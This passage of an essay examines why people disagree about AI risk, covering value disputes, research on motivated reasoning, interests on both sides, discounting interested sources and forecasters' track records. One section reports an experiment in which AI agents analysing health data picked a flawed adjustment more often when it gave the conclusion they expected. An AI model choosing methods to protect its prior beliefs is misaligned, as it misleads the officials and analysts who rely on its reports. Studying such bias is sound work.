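The adversarial collaboration supports the researchers' conclusion less than they suggest. Their other defence is that it reached the same conclusion after months in which hidden values had every chance to surface. But the organisers asked participants to explain why they disagreed about the probability of an event, and how much someone minds an event is no reason to think it more or less probable. Values were also not among the four explanations the study set out to test. Both projects asked how likely an event was, so their finding that people disagree about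 likelihood does little to rule out disagreement about values.

Even in this corpus, disagreements about values reappear when guests move from predicting to recommending. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal, about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will find new places without help. The other two are about whether the change is desirable on balance, and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms, which are questions of value. Evidence could settle both causal questions without settling what a finance minister should do. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.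 Different forecasts may explain part of that gap, but people can also want different things from an economy.

In a September 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center on a more ordinary kind of AI risk, experts mixed facts, causes and values in answers of a sentence or two. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, observed that investors had stopped worrying that AI would fail, or that it would work too well and ruin software firms, and now feared overvalued companies and circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. The center asked its panel of finance experts whether the money invested in AI puts the wider economy at risk, and whether the way money flows within the industry makes this worse.

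Chicago Booth Review printed six of the replies, which show how those panellists reasoned but not how many panellists held each view. Darrell Duffie of Stanford and Jonathan Parker of MIT both accepted that chip suppliers are financing chip buyers. Duffie said this makes the system more fragile, while Parker said it keeps the losses inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Their disagreement is purely about cause and effect, and regulators could make progress on it by tracing who would bear the losses if a large customer failed.

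Other panellists made comparisons with 1999. Campbell Harvey of Duke was reminded of Lucent and Nortel, equipment makers that lent to their customers during the internet boom, but answered "uncertain" because Nvidia's finances are much stronger than theirs were. John Cochrane of Stanford also saw a big bet like that of 1999, but disagreed that it endangers the economy because he thinks the worst dangers are those that hit many industries at once, such as war or a financial crisis.

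In a poll, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania and Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed that the economy is at risk. Mester pointed to rising debt and to a stock market dominated by a few companies. Kaplan answered "probably yes" but added that the expected benefits are so high that the bet is extremely favourable. Both answers would count as agreement in a tally, but Kaplan's is an argument for leaving the investment boom alone.

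## How much of the disagreement is motivated reasoning?

People on each side of the AI debate attribute the other side's views to self-interest. Sceptics point out that many safety researchers would need new jobs if the danger were small. Worried researchers answer that staff at AI companies hold shares that would lose value if governments thought the danger was large. Both remarks can be true without showing that anyone's wishes have changed their estimate of the danger. Such an effect is hard to show even in a laboratory.

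### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals that people may have when they think about a question. An accuracy goal is to reach the right answer, whatever it is, and a directional goal is to reach a particular answer. An analyst can have both at once, wanting to be right about AI while hoping to find that it is safe.

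People generally reason better when they are trying to be accurate. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Tetlock, who later studied superforecasters, found that this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence.

Kunda argued that people with a directional goal, meaning a conclusion they want to reach, try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias comes in when they gather material, because they recall only part of what they know. They don't notice that with a different goal they could have argued the opposite. An analyst can therefore check every step of an argument, feel objective and still be biased.

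Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review the stages at which motivated reasoning can occur. When people choose what to read, they tend to pick sources that agree with them, and even clinical psychologists do this when making a diagnosis. The tendency varies a lot between studies, partly because people also read their opponents to rebut them. People remember welcome information slightly better than unwelcome information. The bias is clearest when they judge evidence already in front of them. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each side was more critical of the study it disliked, objecting to flaws such as small samples and missing controls.

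People can also choose the comparison or statistical rule that favors the conclusion they want. In one experiment, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are. Most people ignore the frequency of green cars. But when participants answered as if they were the lawyer for the green car company, they used it, and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the car was green when green cars were rare. They were right to use it, so a reviewer who checked only their arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Someone assessing AI risk has the same freedom in choosing a reference class, such as past centuries or past technologies.

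Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning is especially common when information is ambiguous. Forecasting AI catastrophe involves a lot of ambiguous information, and forecasters may wait decades to learn whether their estimates were accurate.

### Distrust without a motive

People with strong priors have good reason to be more skeptical of evidence that contradicts them, so the death penalty experiment does not by itself prove bias. Suppose two analysts read a trial which finds that AI gives novices no help with laboratory work. Beforehand, one was 95% sure that AI helps and the other thought it only 5% likely. Both believe that one in five such trials is so flawed that its result is no better than a coin toss, and that the rest are correct.

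By Bayes' rule, the first analyst should now think it 71% likely that this trial is one of the flawed ones, and the second should think it 12% likely. Only the first will look for mistakes in the method, even though both have read the same pages and neither prefers a particular result. But the first analyst's belief that AI helps should still fall from 95% to 68%. An analyst who finds a reason to dismiss the trial and stays at 95% has given it no weight.

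Outside such examples, nobody knows exactly what an analyst believed beforehand, and people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether any experiment can separate the effects of desires from those of prior beliefs. Kunda tried to do so by giving men and women an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. Prior beliefs alone would not easily produce that pattern.

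A more recent experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured beliefs and wishes separately. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of an invented study of it. Some saw the study's results and others did not, which showed how people rated the methods without a result to like or dislike. Both beliefs and wishes affected the ratings. This design still doesn't separate the two completely, because someone may believe that a policy works only because they would like it to.

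### Politicians, officials and researchers

Another approach is to keep the numbers the same and change what they are about. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors saw figures on two suppliers of a public service and had to say which performed better, a question with only one correct answer. Some saw the suppliers labelled A and B, while others saw them labelled public and private, a comparison on which Danish politicians have strong opinions. Councillors tended to misread the figures when the correct answer went against their views on privatisation.

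Prior attitudes mattered more when councillors had more evidence to interpret. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the bias, since a politician can explain away one awkward figure more easily than several. A survey of 1,006 Danish citizens found much the same pattern, so experience of using evidence in office did not seem to protect the councillors. Dahlmann and Petersen, who helped to run the study, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they doubt that many Danish politicians could keep denying unambiguous evidence for years and still win elections.

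Voters choose councillors partly for their opinions, but officials are supposed to put theirs aside. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested whether staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development do so. The staff's ideological leanings also affected how they interpreted data, even though their employers were explicitly committed to using evidence impartially.

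The finding that people who are good with numbers are the most biased has not held up well. It came from research on "motivated numeracy", from which the Danish experiments borrowed their design, and which suggested that such people are better at explaining away what they dislike. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported in 2023 that numerical ability had no association with politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the wider evidence as divided, with some studies finding that better reasoners are less biased. An official therefore has no good reason to expect an AI expert to be more or less biased than a layperson.

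Researchers have more freedom than someone reading a table, because they decide how to analyse the data. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for bias in an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy before they started. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

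Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report that it had more positive effects on support for welfare, while teams against it tended to report more negative effects. After they adjusted for each team's size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the difference was as large as moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates. About two-thirds of the difference came from combinations of five choices about method, such as whether to count all immigrants in a country or only each year's arrivals, though no single choice mattered much. Other researchers in the experiment, who reviewed the methods without seeing the results, rated the moderate teams' methods highest on average.

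Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) challenged this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but argued that the way Borjas and Breznau had coded academic disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams. Those estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and when they were included, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their wider check, in which ideology had no significant effect in 81 of 84 versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, where they deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

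Even if Borjas and Breznau's coding was defensible, the evidence is weak. The average estimates of the opposing teams hardly differed until they adjusted for discipline, and only nine teams were against immigration. A reader commenting on the blog post asked which result a supporter of immigration would want. Many left-wing academics would be pleased to learn that immigration increases support for welfare, but some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce that support. To study motivated reasoning, researchers have to know which result people want, and they may not be able to infer this from people's political labels.

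Motivated reasoning is easier to test in peer review, because an experimenter can change a paper's conclusion and leave the rest alone. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic study in which psychologists reviewed one of two versions of a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript significantly higher when it reported that the activists had higher well-being than other students than when it reported lower well-being. In a later experiment, Norwegian researchers rated a research design more highly when its conclusion favoured the left. These studies show that conclusions affect judgements of method, but they show less clearly why, because the participants may simply have found one result more plausible.

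### How people and AI agents judge evidence about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used the same kind of table as the Danish study to test how Germans judge AI. In one version, 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with how municipal clerks had handled their parking permits, while 202 were satisfied and 41 dissatisfied with an AI system. The clerks have more satisfied customers, but the AI has the higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the figures swapped, or saw the options labelled only "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". This first study had 1,692 participants. A second, with 2,464, used self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

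When the table had neutral labels, people's feelings about AI did not affect their accuracy. In the parking example, when the table named AI, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the neutral group to get the answer right if it suited their feelings, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly contradicted their feelings. The effect for self-driving cars was similar. For reoffending, unwelcome results lowered accuracy, but welcome results did not raise it. Views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had much less influence, except on unwelcome results about reoffending, where they lowered accuracy by up to 15 points.

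The bias affected people who liked AI as well as people who disliked it. But only 52% of participants chose the correct answer about parking permits, barely better than tossing a coin, so many were probably guessing. Someone who guesses in line with an existing opinion instead of working out the percentages is being lazy, which is different from protecting that opinion. The study also concerned the performance of three particular systems, a much easier question than whether AI threatens humanity.

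Analysts increasingly hand data analysis to AI agents, and these agents are also sensitive to labels. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) ran four agents 1,800 times on invented data about medicine, elections and war. In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure did cause it in these records, raising the odds by 80% to 90%. The records were identical in every condition except for the name of the exposure, which was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "exposure X".

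All four agents had indicated beforehand that alcohol was the most likely of the three to cause this cancer and the vaccine the least likely. Three of them then consistently found harm from alcohol but usually not from the vaccine. One of these, GLM-5.2, found harm in every alcohol run and in 12% of vaccine runs. The fourth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly changed its verdicts with the label. The agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also more likely to find manipulation in an election when it was labelled Venezuelan rather than American.

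Using background knowledge about alcohol is reasonable, so Yang also examined how the agents reached their answers. The records included doctor's visits and medication from after the exposure. An analyst who adjusts for these will hide part of the harm, because the exposure may have caused them. Claude Opus 4.8 based its answer on this flawed adjustment in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs. Yang then made a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment produced a false appearance of harm:

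| Share of GLM-5.2's runs that used the flawed adjustment | Alcohol | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure harmful, adjustment hides the harm | 40% | 72% |
| Exposure harmless, adjustment creates false harm | 20% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 thus used the flawed adjustment more often when the adjustment gave the answer the agent already thought likely. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Claude avoided the adjustment under both labels in the second set, and GPT-5.6 Sol never based its answer on the adjustment in either set.

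Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, and argues that if an agent honestly thought the two exposures needed different methods, it would have kept using those methods when the data changed. That argument is not quite conclusive, because an agent unsure which method is right could reasonably take an implausible result as a sign that it had chosen the wrong one, just as the analyst with a strong prior doubted the trial. But according to the codebook, the visits and medication came from the follow-up period, so the agent had little reason for honest doubt. Yang uses "motivated reasoning" to mean protecting a belief the agent already holds, and the experiments don't show that an agent wants anything.

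A ministry faces the same practical problem either way. Colleagues may know a human analyst's leanings, but an official who asks an agent to summarise incident data seldom knows what assumptions the agent started with. Yang did not test questions about AI itself. A further study could easily label the same accident records as coming from AI systems in one condition and from conventional software in another, then check whether an agent judges AI systems more leniently.

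### What is known about AI risk analysts

No published experiment appears to have tested professional AI risk assessors in any of these ways. The adversarial collaboration described earlier left open whether motivated reasoning contributed to the continued disagreement between its two groups. The evidence on councillors, officials and reviewers makes it likely that AI analysts are also biased to some degree, since nothing suggests that they differ from other people in this respect, but it does not measure how much of their disagreement this bias explains.

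Small biases could explain a large disagreement. Suppose two analysts both start with a 2% estimate of catastrophe and read ten independent findings that, judged correctly, should not change it. One treats each finding as 1.3 times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and the other makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. After ten findings, the first is at 22% and the second at 0.15%. That is nearly as far apart as the sceptics and the concerned group were when their collaboration began, yet a colleague who checked any one of the twenty judgements would probably have accepted it.

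Different priors could produce the same disagreement without any bias, so the size of the disagreement does not prove motivated reasoning. Nor does the match between analysts' jobs and their opinions, because people already worried about AI are more likely to join safety organisations, and people who think it harmless are more likely to help build it. To find out whether the job then changes the opinion, researchers would need to follow people from before they were hired, or ask them to judge the methods of safety studies with the results hidden.

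### Interests on both sides

In the absence of such studies, the debate relies on accusation. Nearly every motive that people allege against one camp has a counterpart in the other:

| Interest | How it could raise an estimate of risk | How it could lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it | Warnings delay sales and invite lawsuits |
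| Investment | Owners of security firms gain from fear of attacks | Owners of AI and chip companies gain from confidence |
| Regulatory advantage | Big companies can afford rules that would sink small rivals | Companies without rules avoid the cost of testing and delay |
| Career | Grants and jobs in AI safety depend on there being a danger | Jobs at AI companies, and reputations built on calling AI overhyped, depend on the danger being small |
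| Group loyalty | A circle of friends expects catastrophe | A circle of friends finds such talk embarrassing |
| Mission and hope | Helping to save humanity gives life a purpose | So does helping AI to cure diseases |

Money is the easiest of these motives to see and to declare. But a researcher with no shares may find it harder to disappoint close friends than to lose a bonus, and disclosure forms do not cover that social pressure.

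A dispute in late 2026 shows how hard it is to argue from motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

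Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but it isn't obvious which outcome would serve it best. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported from a securities filing that the company has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Slower progress would make those commitments harder to pay for. But a compulsory wait would also hold back a rival that was about to overtake Anthropic, and expensive testing might discourage new companies from entering the market. As with immigration and welfare, anyone who alleges motivated reasoning must first assume what the other person wants.

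The same charge could be made against Sacks. He made a career in technology investment, and investors in young AI companies have reason to dislike rules that favour established ones. He also advises an administration that has so far preferred voluntary commitments, a record he might be expected to defend. None of this shows that he is wrong about Amodei's plan. The psychologist Dan Kahan said in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that research on this bias should make people humble, unless their own motivated reasoning leads them to see the bias only in those who disagree with them.

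Some facts in the dispute are weak evidence of motive, even if they seem strong. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Large companies would be likely to agree if they wanted to shut out small competitors, or if their leaders had seen something alarming in their own laboratories. The agreement is about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it should hardly change anyone's opinion of why they spoke.

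Sacks's charge contains a prediction that people can examine without knowing anyone's motives. If the plan would lead to capture, it should impose costs that a newcomer could not bear, or give the existing companies influence over the choice of evaluators. Lawyers and economists can look for both in the text of a bill. The plan could work well even if Amodei's reasons for it are selfish, and it could entrench his company even if they are sincere.

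### What a belief's origin can tell us

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is a poor reason to believe anything about molecules, but chemists established by other means that benzene does have a ring structure.

Arguments about "TESCREAL" come close to this fallacy when people use them to settle questions of risk. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the term for overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that share a concern with humanity's far future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the ambition to build general AI through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the same discriminatory attitudes persist among people who pursue general AI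 today. Their account covers many people who warn of extinction and many who promise utopia.

If the history is right, it helps explain why wealthy donors paid for some kinds of research and neglected others. It may also be a reason to look for neglected harms, such as those to people whom the movements' founders held in contempt. But it can't show whether an advanced AI would escape human control, because that depends on how such systems work. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that readers can assess without knowing anything about eugenics. They say that nobody can properly test a system for safety until someone has defined what it is for, and that developers should therefore build systems with specific uses.

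One could write an equally unflattering history of confidence in technology, including the factory owners who assured Victorian parliaments that their machines were harmless. A legislator would learn just as little from it about the next AI model.

The origin of a claim does matter when a reader has to take someone's word for it. An interest in the result can affect what people report even if they don't lie, since they can run another test when the first goes badly, or publish a good result sooner. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had paid for them. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference.

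Bayes' rule shows how far to discount such a source. Suppose an official thinks an AI model equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a tester reports whether it passed. In this invented example, the tester with a stake in the result gives more models the benefit of the doubt:

| | Tester with no stake | Tester with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting a pass if the model is safe | 90% | 98% |
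| Chance of reporting a pass if it is dangerous | 20% | 60% |
| Official's belief that it is safe after a pass | 82% | 62% |
| Official's belief that it is dangerous after a fail | 89% | 95% |

A pass from the interested tester should still make the official more confident, but by much less. A fail from the same tester is more convincing than one from an independent tester, because it goes against the tester's interest. For example, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is a reason to believe the result even if a suspicious reader could call it good publicity.

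How much readers should discount a claim for its source's interests therefore depends on how much of the evidence they can check. If a company publishes its data and methods and outsiders repeat the test, its interest hardly matters. If it chooses which results to release, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence about its research, readers have to rely on its judgement and should allow for its stake. The same applies to a safety charity that publishes its most frightening test and leaves out the unremarkable ones. Anyone can assess Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days on its merits, whatever they think of his motives. But if he supports it with claims about what an unreleased Anthropic model can do, they have to rely on the company's word until an outsider has tested the model.

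## Whose forecasts about AI have been accurate?

Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone can check it against what happened, whatever interests the forecaster had. Researchers have done this for superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public. Most of these groups underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Their forecasts of AI's effects on society were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and at least one person who predicted the technology well was wrong about the politics.

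### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance has allowed for its not happening, so nobody can mark the forecast simply right or wrong. The Brier score, a widely used scoring rule, measures how far it missed. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can score 0.25 on each by answering 50%, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than that person.

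The squaring removes any reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person says 100% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Without the squaring, exaggerating would improve the expected score from 0.42 to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if an honest answer gets the best expected score.

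A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and if about four in five of their 80% ranges for quantities contain the true figure. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is less well calibrated, because they are too cautious, but scores 0.01.

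### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, and later drew on it for the sceptics in its adversarial collaboration. Forecasting Research Institute staff recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

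| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% forecast has a score of 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. One miss does not prove bad calibration, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four misses are harder to attribute to chance. Superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But the four results are not independent, because the same improvement in language models drove all of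 them.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts' errors on climate offset their lead on AI. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In these examples the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which helped them with AI and hurt them with climate. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore partly reflect a general confidence in technology, as well as a better understanding of AI.

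Two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters in 2022. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. Expertise still helped, since educated members of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

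Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed these predictions in 2023 and judged that, as a group, the researchers had got the pace about right.

### One year, seven questions

Epoch AI reviewed a much shorter test, a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Participants could also give an 80% range for each answer:

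| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
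| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. This is less impressive than it looks, because the ranges cover only seven outcomes and most participants gave no range. Those who did were slightly too cautious on three of the tests and far too confident about revenue. Carlini (2025) asked his readers thirty questions about AI and was surprised by how narrow many of their ranges were.

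The 20-point miss on Cybench had two likely causes. Some participants called the test hard without working out where its trend was heading. Others expected AI companies not to publish good hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny. They misjudged the companies' motives, or at least gave them too much weight. The participants also put only a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its rating of its models' risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did within the year. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

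The survey gave participants a starting revenue figure that was several months old. The bolder participants assumed revenue would triple, which would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. The companies' combined revenue rate grew by a factor of 4.8.

The choice of participants and questions limits what this record can show. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and X. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. About half of the survey tracked tests related to AI research, the subject on which *AI 2027* depends. The group that wrote *AI 2027* also collaborated on the review. A survey by labour economists would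 probably have asked more about wages.

Even on these questions, people who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than people who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This would make sense if the two groups disagree more about what high AI scores mean than about how fast those scores will rise. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects such machines to take decades, disagree in this way.

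### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over the eighteen months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

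Many of the forecasts in his review come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as leading AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In 2025, the median expert forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Todd, who also sits on the panel, forecast 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

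A forecast about programming failed even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The forecast was too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages make it look.

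These panels greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, that median would imply about a 4.5% chance by the end of 2026. A year after the survey, Murphy and colleagues' panel expected faster progress, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd reports that OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

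Todd had put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would do it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, dismissed that forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one correct bold forecast doesn't establish a track record, since a search through hundreds of public figures' predictions after the event will turn up somebody who was right.

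Todd chose which forecasts to review, and his reputation was at stake because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030. He reports his own errors, though, most of which were in the cautious direction. The date of the review also skews its results, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as AI passes it but cannot prove too high until the year is over. A review in October will therefore overstate the share of underestimates, even if the forecasters erred equally often in both directions. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may yet turn out too high, but he could not count it as a miss in October.

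The same caution applies to *AI 2027*, because its lead author and a co-author graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July at about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a higher figure in February, and they explain why they didn't do this. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at, though it predicted faster progress than occurred. It also underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the leading company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

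### A panel that moved, and a moving target

Superforecasters have changed their views of AI more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in 2022 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that general AI exists, while experts gave 45.5%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, when both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by those dates. The comparison is rough because the people and definitions differ from those of 2022, but it suggests that superforecasters have about doubled their estimate while experts have hardly changed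 theirs.

In both the first and eighth waves of the panel, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Between the two waves, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Superforecasters also expect AI to succeed sooner at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Their median forecast is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

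That milestone comes from METR's time horizons, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models succeed more often at shorter tasks. Checking a forecast of one against the other therefore reveals little about the forecast's accuracy.

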